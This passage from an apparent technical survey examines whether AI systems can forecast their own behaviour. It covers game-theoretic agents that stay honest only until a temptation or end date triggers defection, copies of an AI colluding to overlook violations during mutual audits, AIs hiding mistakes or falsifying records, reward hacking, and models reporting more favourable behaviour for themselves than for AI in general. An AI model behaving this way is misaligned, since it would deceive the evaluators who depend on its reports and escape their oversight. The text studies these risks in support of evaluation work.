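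Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. In one version, a developer repeatedly adjusts the forecast to match the outcomes that followed the previous forecast, treating those outcomes as given. Starting from 0.90 in the example, the forecasts go to 0.82, 0.804 and 0.801, approaching 0.80, the accurate forecast. This assumes f stays the same, but training a model on its own record can change its behavior.

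Scoring becomes even less informative if the AI fully controls its conduct. It can earn a perfect score by forecasting a 100% chance that each record will be honest and keeping them all honest, or by forecasting 0% and falsifying them all. The score rewards predictable conduct, so an evaluator who wants honest records has to reward honesty separately.

### Keeping promises for the sake of later trust

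An agent that cares only about its own gains may still keep a promise because it wants people to trust it later. Suppose it gains v from each future task on which people trust it, and values each task δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1. If it breaks its word, nobody trusts it again. It will keep its word as long as the one-off gain g from breaking it satisfies

g < v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = vδ/(1 − δ).

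With v = 1 and δ = 0.99, the right side is 99, so the agent resists any temptation worth less than 99 times the value of being trusted on one task. If only n tasks remain after the current one, the limit falls to vδ(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

| Tasks remaining | Largest gain the agent will resist |
|---|---|
| no end | 99 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent that could gain 20 by cheating will keep its word while at least 23 tasks remain and break it once fewer than 23 remain. It will also break its word at any time if the stakes rise sharply, for instance if it gets control of a payment worth 150 to it.

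A known end date can undermine trust long before that date. If people know that the agent only calculates and that every task offers some gain from cheating, they won't trust it on the last task. The agent then has nothing to lose by cheating on the task before that, so people won't trust it there either, and so on back to the first task. An uncertain end date avoids this. If each task has a 1% chance of being the last, the limit of 99 falls to about 49 but never reaches 0.

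Leike describes a repeated game in which two agents each cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent cooperates until some round t, or until the other defects, and defects from then on. An agent whose t is infinite never defects first. Against such an agent, defecting gains 1/4 now and loses 1/2 in every later round, so cooperating is better if the discount factor δ is above 1/3. But for the first 1,000 rounds, an agent that plans to defect in round 1,001 behaves exactly like one that will never defect first.

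A good record therefore can't distinguish a reliable agent from a calculating one if every past temptation was too small to sway a calculating agent. The hypothesis that the agent is calculating is a late-change hypothesis, with a large enough temptation or an end date as the trigger. Honest behavior before the trigger doesn't make that hypothesis less likely.

As with other hidden triggers, an evaluator can try to tell the two apart by staging a convincing temptation. The evaluator can also make the distinction matter less by limiting what the agent could gain, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments. It is unclear whether current language models value later trust in a similar way. If a model doesn't, this argument is no reason to expect it to keep its promises.

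### Agents that have to predict each other

A calculating agent and its evaluator each have to predict what the other will do. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that two such players can learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game if each initially gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability. This condition, which they called a "grain of truth", implies the absolute continuity that the merging theorem requires. If both players also choose what is best given their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

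It is hard to find a set of strategies that works for both players. Each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, and the other must have considered that strategy possible. Leike's set of "cooperate until round t" strategies meets this condition, because the best response to any beliefs about which of them the other player is using is also in the set. If "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is added, the larger set no longer meets the condition, because the best response to some beliefs lies outside it.

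John Nachbar showed that the problem is general. Suppose an AI falsifies one of two records each day, and an evaluator has time to audit only one. The evaluator wants to pick the false record, and the AI wants the evaluator to pick the other one. For games like this, Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
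- For every strategy that randomizes, the set has one that doesn't, and whose every action has at least some fixed probability under the randomizing strategy.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. In the audit game, a player who maximizes expected payoff will randomize only if both choices have exactly equal expected payoffs. If the payoffs vary by small random amounts from a continuous range, the probability of a tie is zero, so neither player randomizes. If they could then predict each other, the AI would avoid every audit and the evaluator would catch every false record, which is impossible.

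In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a way around these results using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program can ask it whether any program, including itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. If a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then outputs the opposite of the answer, any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random, with equal probabilities, so the program outputs 1 half the time. This is the same fixed point as for the AI that does the opposite of what people forecast.

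They used such an oracle to construct a set that contains every strategy a computer can carry out and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this set because some of its randomizing strategies have no suitable deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the set allows only countably many possible payoff rules, which rules out arbitrary small changes to the payoffs.

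Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

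Players who don't know the rules of the game may still fail to find a best response. In Leike's example, one player repeats a fixed pattern and the other always makes the same move, so they earn average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The second player could do better, but each believes that any change would probably bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player using it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1.

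Even then, the players generally don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise. Mutual prediction also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Leike points out that players in the repeated game above may settle on defecting forever, since that is also an equilibrium.

### Agents that have to predict themselves

Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behavior instead of planning over all possible sequences of actions. At each step it estimates the reward each available action would bring if it later acted as it predicts, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

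Suppose such an agent loses 1 unit if it reports a mistake now, 5 units if it hides the mistake and confesses later, and nothing if it hides the mistake and never confesses. If it gives itself a 90% chance of confessing later, hiding has an expected loss of 4.5 units, so it reports the mistake. If it gives itself a 10% chance, the expected loss is 0.5 units, so it hides the mistake. The agent's forecast of its later conduct therefore determines what it does now. This is compatible with Levi's thesis, because the agent forecasts only its later actions and chooses its present one.

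Self-AIXI faces its own grain-of-truth problem. Its predictions should become accurate if its actual strategy is among those it considers possible, but that strategy depends on the predictions. The 2023 proof assumed this condition without giving a set of strategies that met it. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a set using a reflective oracle, but left open whether another assumption holds, about how the agent would behave after actions it doesn't normally take.

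In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the need for that assumption by making the agent explore. They prove that, given suitable settings and a grain of truth, the agent's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment and directly predicts the reward that will follow each action.

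Exploration conflicts with an agent's promises never to do something. AIQI picks an action at random on a fixed share of steps. If that share is 1% and there are ten actions, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each step of taking a particular forbidden action it would otherwise avoid, and a 63% chance of taking it at least once within 1,000 steps.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions and their surroundings together. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Under standard game theory, a player facing an exact copy of itself in a single round of Leike's game should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's. An agent of this kind expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, expecting a payoff of 3/4 rather than the 1/4 it would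 expect from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues present this as a new route to cooperation, but it could also help copies of an AI work against an evaluator. Suppose two copies audit each other's records, and each would gain if both overlooked violations. Each could take its own willingness to overlook them as evidence that the other would too. The copies could then collude even if they were prevented from communicating.

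## Experiments on how well language models predict themselves

With training, some language models can predict details of their own next reply better than other models can predict them. They are much worse at predicting how often they will behave in a certain way across many situations, and those predictions are usually no more accurate than a guess about AI systems in general. An evaluator gains little by asking a model about itself if an outsider could give an equally good answer.

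### Predicting one short reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character of the reply to a certain prompt, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with its prediction. At first, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question.

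Finetuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers raised its accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. But the model could have learned its habits from these examples, just as an outsider would. Binder and colleagues therefore finetuned a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behavior, and compared the two.

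| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

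In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by finetuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates the start of its reply internally and uses that to predict the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for long replies. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about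 itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### The dispute over privileged access

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same examples lacks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because the two models differ in many ways, including the data they learned from. A fairer comparison would use an outsider nearly identical to the model it predicts.

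They tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. The test used pairs of sentences that were almost the same, except that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. A model's direct preference is

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model gives to producing each sentence. Its stated preference comes from asking it which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match a near twin's.

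Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's stated preferences matched the other's direct preferences, and being the same model added nothing beyond similarity. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they understood them, but their stated and direct preferences agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

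These findings don't contradict the earlier experiment, because none of the 21 models was trained to predict itself, and Binder's models also did badly without that training. But the findings make the 17-point gap for Llama harder to interpret. Finetuning a model nearly identical to Llama on the same examples would show how much of that gap comes from privileged access, but neither study did this.

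*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without any special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting one of the next ten words and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to those decisions than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were, so it did more than report its first impulse. But the other predictors were again different models, so the objection about similarity still applies.

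Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say introspection requires a method more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They had models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature (the randomness of their word choices) was high or low. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance.

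An evaluator can use an accurate forecast without knowing whether it came from introspection. Privileged access matters when nobody outside the model can make the same forecast, which is also when an evaluator has the most reason to ask the model for one.

### Predicting tendencies across many situations

An evaluator can find out how a model replies to one prompt by running the model on it. Measuring how often the model gives in to pressure across many topics takes far more work, so a reliable answer from the model itself would be more valuable there. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can give reliable answers to such questions.

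The study used nine evaluations. Four covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer because the user insists on a different one) and reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points). Three covered misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure and extreme acts such as blackmail. In the last two, the model worked as an airline's service agent, and the scores were how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it passed a customer to a human. The twelve model entries came from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning on and with it off.

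Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are academic subjects, and the model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons under pressure. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly with the measured ones, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0, because its predictions don't identify the conditions where the risk is higher.

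| Source of the forecast | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model acting as analyst | the same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | the exact test questions | +0.24 |
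| The model, about AI agents in general | the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | no question to any model | +0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. It means a straight-line formula based on the forecasts would account for about 6% of the variation in measured rates, compared with 28% for a correlation of 0.53.

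The models made better forecasts when they saw the exact questions, but asking about "you" did not help. Forecasts about AI agents in general were at least as good (+0.28, compared with +0.24 for "you"), though a difference this small could be chance. The +0.35 for other models is less comparable because it averages several models' answers, which partly cancels their errors. In a more direct check, each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with that of other models, so they were almost as accurate about other models as about the model giving them.

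Perhaps the models behave so similarly that there is little for each to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behavior and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. For factual knowledge it was only about 0.04, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached about 0.97 when they worked as airline agents, so there was much more to know, and the other models' average behavior was useless for predicting rule-breaking (−0.09). But the models' forecasts about themselves reached only +0.11. Those forecasts were also harder to make, because the models saw only how each conversation began.

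The models had some information about themselves. Forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behavior after accounting for the other models' average behavior. Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy, and some of it may reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

Models might also know their tendencies but be unwilling to admit them. Survey researchers address this reluctance in people by asking how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. If adding "I have cheated on my taxes" to the list raises the average count from 2.0 to 2.3, about 30% of respondents have cheated, although nobody has admitted it individually. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behavior. This makes simple reluctance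 an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

### A bias in the model's own favor

Models predicted more favorable results for themselves than for others. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With a bias of this size, a model that expects AI agents to misbehave in 25% of cases would predict 10% for itself. Seeing the exact questions reduced the gap to 0.09. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for others.

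Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every academic subject, but its measured rates varied by subject. The other models' average behavior predicted that variation with a correlation of +0.37.

Adding 15 percentage points to such answers would not correct them, because it would raise every rate equally and still not show which situations are more dangerous. Asking the model about AI agents in general removes much of the bias without reducing accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answer of "I would not" should not reassure anyone.

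### Larger models and models trained on their own records

The three frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement. When given the exact questions, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the frontier models' forecasts fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Reasoning improved the forecasts that two of the three frontier models made from the exact questions, and it improved their forecasts about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

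If models predict their own behavior poorly, developers could try to train them to do it better. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behavior, and all four became better at predicting the kind of behavior in the records. But the models use the same weights to predict their behavior and to act, so finetuning also changed how they acted. If a model gives in to pressure 40% of the time and learns to predict 40%, but the training lowers its rate to 30%, its prediction describes how it behaved before the training.

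A developer could measure the new behavior, finetune the original model on a record of it, and repeat until reaching a fixed point, where a model trained on the record still behaves as the record describes. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. Their measure of how readily a model agrees changed by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, so Gemma was already close to a fixed point.

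Training on these records can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On demographic bias, finetuning raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior by 0.41. But it also made Gemma more typical, which raised the correlation between the other models' average behavior and Gemma's by 0.12, so the gain specific to self-reports was 0.29. There was no consistent gain across other kinds of behavior.

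### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A wider range of questions gives a similar picture. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave 18 models nine types of task:

- saying whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer, and how likely this is
- choosing which of three changes would have the most effect, or which part of a prompt matters most
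- predicting its full output, or how often some feature would appear in it
- estimating the chance that its answer is correct, or recalling how confident it was earlier
- writing an edit that would change its answer

Zeng and colleagues compare each model with a dummy predictor based on the model's overall behavior, not on the particular question. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, the dummy always predicts "no change" and is right 95% of the time. The skill score is the model's score minus the dummy's, so a model that also predicts correctly 95% of the time has a skill of 0.

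DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147. Skill can't exceed 1 minus the dummy's score, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. In the example, perfect answers would have a skill of only 0.05.

One failure of self-prediction involves a simple arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, so their combined weight is 125 + 498 = 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 3. When asked in advance, all three models described the reasoning they considered correct and predicted that they would ignore the note and give the same answer as before. This prediction matched only Claude's usual behavior.

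Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each model with 1 point for a correct self-prediction and half a point for using the required format.

| Model | Average skill before | Average skill after | Share of the gain in raw score from better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

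The rest of the gain came from using the required format more often, since unreadable replies scored zero. Nearly all the skill that remained after training was in two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit, where the dummy scores zero and any success counts as skill. On the other seven tasks, average skill rose from −0.10 to 0.00 for Llama, from −0.01 to 0.00 for Qwen and from −0.03 to 0.00 for GPT-OSS, so the trained models did about as well as the dummy, which uses only their overall habits.

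The models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models predicted them. After training on one of the tasks, Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than the other did, but Qwen also predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself.

The self-reports had limited practical use. Zeng and colleagues gave an AI auditor a model's own account of its weak points before the auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. The auditor had slightly more success with Llama and Qwen, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

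### Predicting success on a task

Many practical self-predictions are about whether the model will succeed at a task. In another example from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 saw a question along with the answer the test counted as correct, and gave itself a 60% chance of choosing that answer. It chose a different answer in all five trials.

Working on a task doesn't necessarily correct a model's overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

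Some increase in confidence is reasonable as a model works through a task. If a task has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 60% at the start and 77% after five successful steps. But if the model has made an error without noticing it, that chance is already zero, even as the model's confidence keeps rising. An evaluator who asks for a forecast halfway through may therefore get a less reliable one than the model gave at the start.

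### When self-reports and explanations help

Explanations of particular decisions are more informative than general self-descriptions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question, for example about a patient in a heart-disease dataset, and explains its answer. A separate model then predicts, with and without the explanation, how the first would answer a closely related question. If the explanation reflects how the first model decides, it should improve the prediction.

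*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covered 18 models and 7,000 related questions on health, business and ethics. Each model's explanations of its own answers improved predictions of its behavior, by 11% to 37% on the study's normalized scale. These explanations also helped more than ones written by other models, even stronger models, which is evidence of some privileged access. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were egregiously misleading, and an evaluator who reads a single explanation may not know whether it is one of them.

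Questionnaires can also predict behavior, but under narrower conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The other measured attitudes and intentions toward a specific behavior, such as how carefully the model meant to play a card game. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

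When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers about specific behavior had an average correlation of +0.40 with what the models did on the first three tasks, which is similar to results for people. Among those tasks, the correlation was highest for honesty (+0.67) and lowest for risk-taking (+0.22). On implicit bias the correlation was negative, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Big Five personality scores predicted almost none of the models' behavior.

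In separate conversations, the link between models' self-descriptions and their behavior disappeared for most models. It broke down for sycophancy, which depends heavily on what the prompt contains, and held up best for implicit bias and honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that giving models detailed personas to play made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behavior match those descriptions.

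The weak results for the Big Five might mean only that human personality traits are a poor way to describe AI. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 questionnaire items written for language models, on topics such as agreeing too readily, refusing too often and hedging. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were consistent but did not predict their behavior, except on verbosity.

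### How both sets of findings can hold

The positive findings concern using a model's explanation of an answer it has just given to predict its answer to one similar question, whereas the self-reports that failed were about rates across many situations. For example, if an AI records a skipped safety check as done and explains that the deadline left no time for it, an evaluator can reasonably expect it to do the same in the next log with a tight deadline. The same AI might still answer "never" when asked in general terms how often it falsifies records.

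Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training, using 30,000 questions about single replies, and found that the models got better at predicting single replies but their general self-reports improved little. Accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. The correlation for their general self-reports rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

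They offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model processes a prompt, it computes the beginning of its reply, so training only has to teach it to report something already there. But the rate at which it gives in to pressure across 57 academic subjects depends on how its weights respond to many different prompts, so no single computation contains that rate. Training can teach the model this rate as it might teach any other fact, but knowing it won't help the model predict a different kind of behavior.

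Another possible explanation for the questionnaire results is that the model steers its behavior to match its earlier answers, which it can read during the task only when both are in the same conversation. An evaluator could therefore have a model state its intentions at the start of the session in which it will work.

The two sides also use different standards of success. An explanation counts as useful if it improves a forecast. Blandfort and Pawar apply a harder test by asking whether a self-report improves on what the evaluator could learn from other models. Their models' forecasts from the exact questions were also useful by the easier standard.

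### How far ahead the experiments look

Most of these experiments test predictions about a single reply or decision. In Binder's experiments, models predicted a property of one short answer. The longest interactions were in Blandfort and Pawar's airline evaluation, where the agent could take up to 40 steps in a conversation. None of these studies tested a model's predictions of its conduct over 100 or more consecutive tasks.

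The researchers also didn't ask any model how a later version of it would behave. Binder's changed-behavior experiment comes closest, but the model in it described itself after it had already been retrained. To test a claim such as "I will hold the same values after retraining", a researcher would have to record the prediction, retrain the model, and measure the result. Small models would be enough for a first attempt.

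The experiments also provide little evidence about rare behavior. In the blackmail evaluation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing harmful in 20 samples of each of 24 conditions. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude these results because a correlation can't be computed when the rates don't vary. A prediction of "never" would have fit all 480 samples, but even if the samples were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% by the rule of three, or roughly 600 harmful acts in 100,000 such situations.

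## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

An evaluator who must decide today whether to believe an AI's claim about its behavior next year can check whether the AI's forecasts are consistent with each other and whether other informed forecasters agree with them. The AI's accuracy on forecasts that can be checked sooner may also help.

### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose an AI gives each of the next twelve months a 98% chance of having no violation, assuming there were none in the months before it. These figures imply about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of a year without violations. If the AI also states 95% for the year, a bettor who can trade at its probabilities can profit whatever happens.

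1. The bettor sells the AI a ticket for 0.95 that pays 1 if the year is clean.
2. The bettor stakes 0.785 of this money on a clean first month. At the AI's price of 0.98, the stake grows to 0.801 if the month is clean.
3. The bettor stakes the whole return on the second month at the same price, and so on to the twelfth.

After twelve months without a violation, the stake has grown to 1, which covers the payout on the ticket. If there is a violation, the bettor loses the stake but owes nothing on the ticket. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.95 − 0.785 = 0.165. The two parties agree on all twelve bets at the start, so the AI can't avoid this loss by changing its forecast later. It can't avoid the loss by changing its conduct either, although its control over its conduct can distort ordinary scoring rules.

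A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them, exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Coherence doesn't determine which forecast to correct, so the AI could either lower its figure for the year to 78% or raise its monthly figure to 99.6%.

The wording of the question also matters. If the AI gives each month a 98% chance of being clean, without assuming that the earlier months were clean, any figure from 76% to 98% for the whole year is coherent, because the yearly figure depends on how often violations in different months occur together.

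### Consistency checks for language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They gave forecasters built on eight language models logically related questions about real events, asking each question separately. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

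To measure inconsistency, they treat the forecasts as market prices. A bettor who moves a probability from f to p gains ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event with forecast f and its opposite with forecast g, this is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 0.1 more than they should, score 0.01, the threshold at which a forecaster fails a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but they score about 0.06. The measure therefore penalizes the same gap more when forecasts are near 0 or 1, where most claims about rare violations lie.

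The table shows how strongly inconsistency on each rule correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. R is the announced probability.

| Rule | Requirement | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | R(A) + R(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | R(A) = R(B) if A and B mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
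| Consequence | R(A) ≤ R(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | R(A) + R(B) = R(A or B) + R(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | R(A and B) is at most the smaller of R(A) and R(B), and at least R(A) + R(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | R(A or B) is at least the larger of R(A) and R(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | R(A or B) = R(A) + R(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | R(A) × R(B given A) = R(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
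| Two-step conditional | R(A) × R(B given A) × R(C given A and B) = R(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | R(A) = R(A given B) × R(B) + R(A given not B) × (1 − R(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules did best on both sets of questions. This is encouraging for self-predictions because the twelve-month forecasts break a longer version of the same rule. But with so few forecasters and so many rules, some high correlations could be luck. General ability could also explain some of the correlation, since better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules together.

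Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers until they are consistent with each other. This made the model more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy, or its consistency on other rules. They also point out that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by always answering 50%. They have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, so researchers can test forecasters now and compare the results with the outcomes later.

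### Later tests of coherence

In a follow-up, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for the best Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts at once instead of checking one rule at a time. They limit the bettor's total stake to 1. In one example, a model gives probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 to its falling in either. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range, for a guaranteed profit of 0.011. This is also the smallest limit on how far each forecast may move that still allows the whole set to be made coherent.

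Researchers asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, each in a separate session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

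The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. An irrelevant remark, such as that the user's gut feeling was 70%, could raise GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence roughly tenfold. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. An evaluator testing an AI's self-predictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answers can easily make the new ones fit.

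The method works for any horizon. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and found average profits of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008. These figures don't show whether the ten-year forecasts will be as accurate as the two-year ones, because a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

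Training for coherence may work better than adjusting the answers afterward. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), researchers trained a model with a penalty for forecasts that a bettor could exploit. This removed the incoherence they measured and also made the model more accurate about facts than a comparison model. But the training also used known answers, which nobody has for how an AI will behave years from now.

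### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

An evaluator can also score a forecast against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's reward falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

A simple model shows why this can encourage honesty. Suppose a forecaster wants to be close to both the true answer θ and the other forecasters' average m, and minimizes the expected value of

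a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)²,

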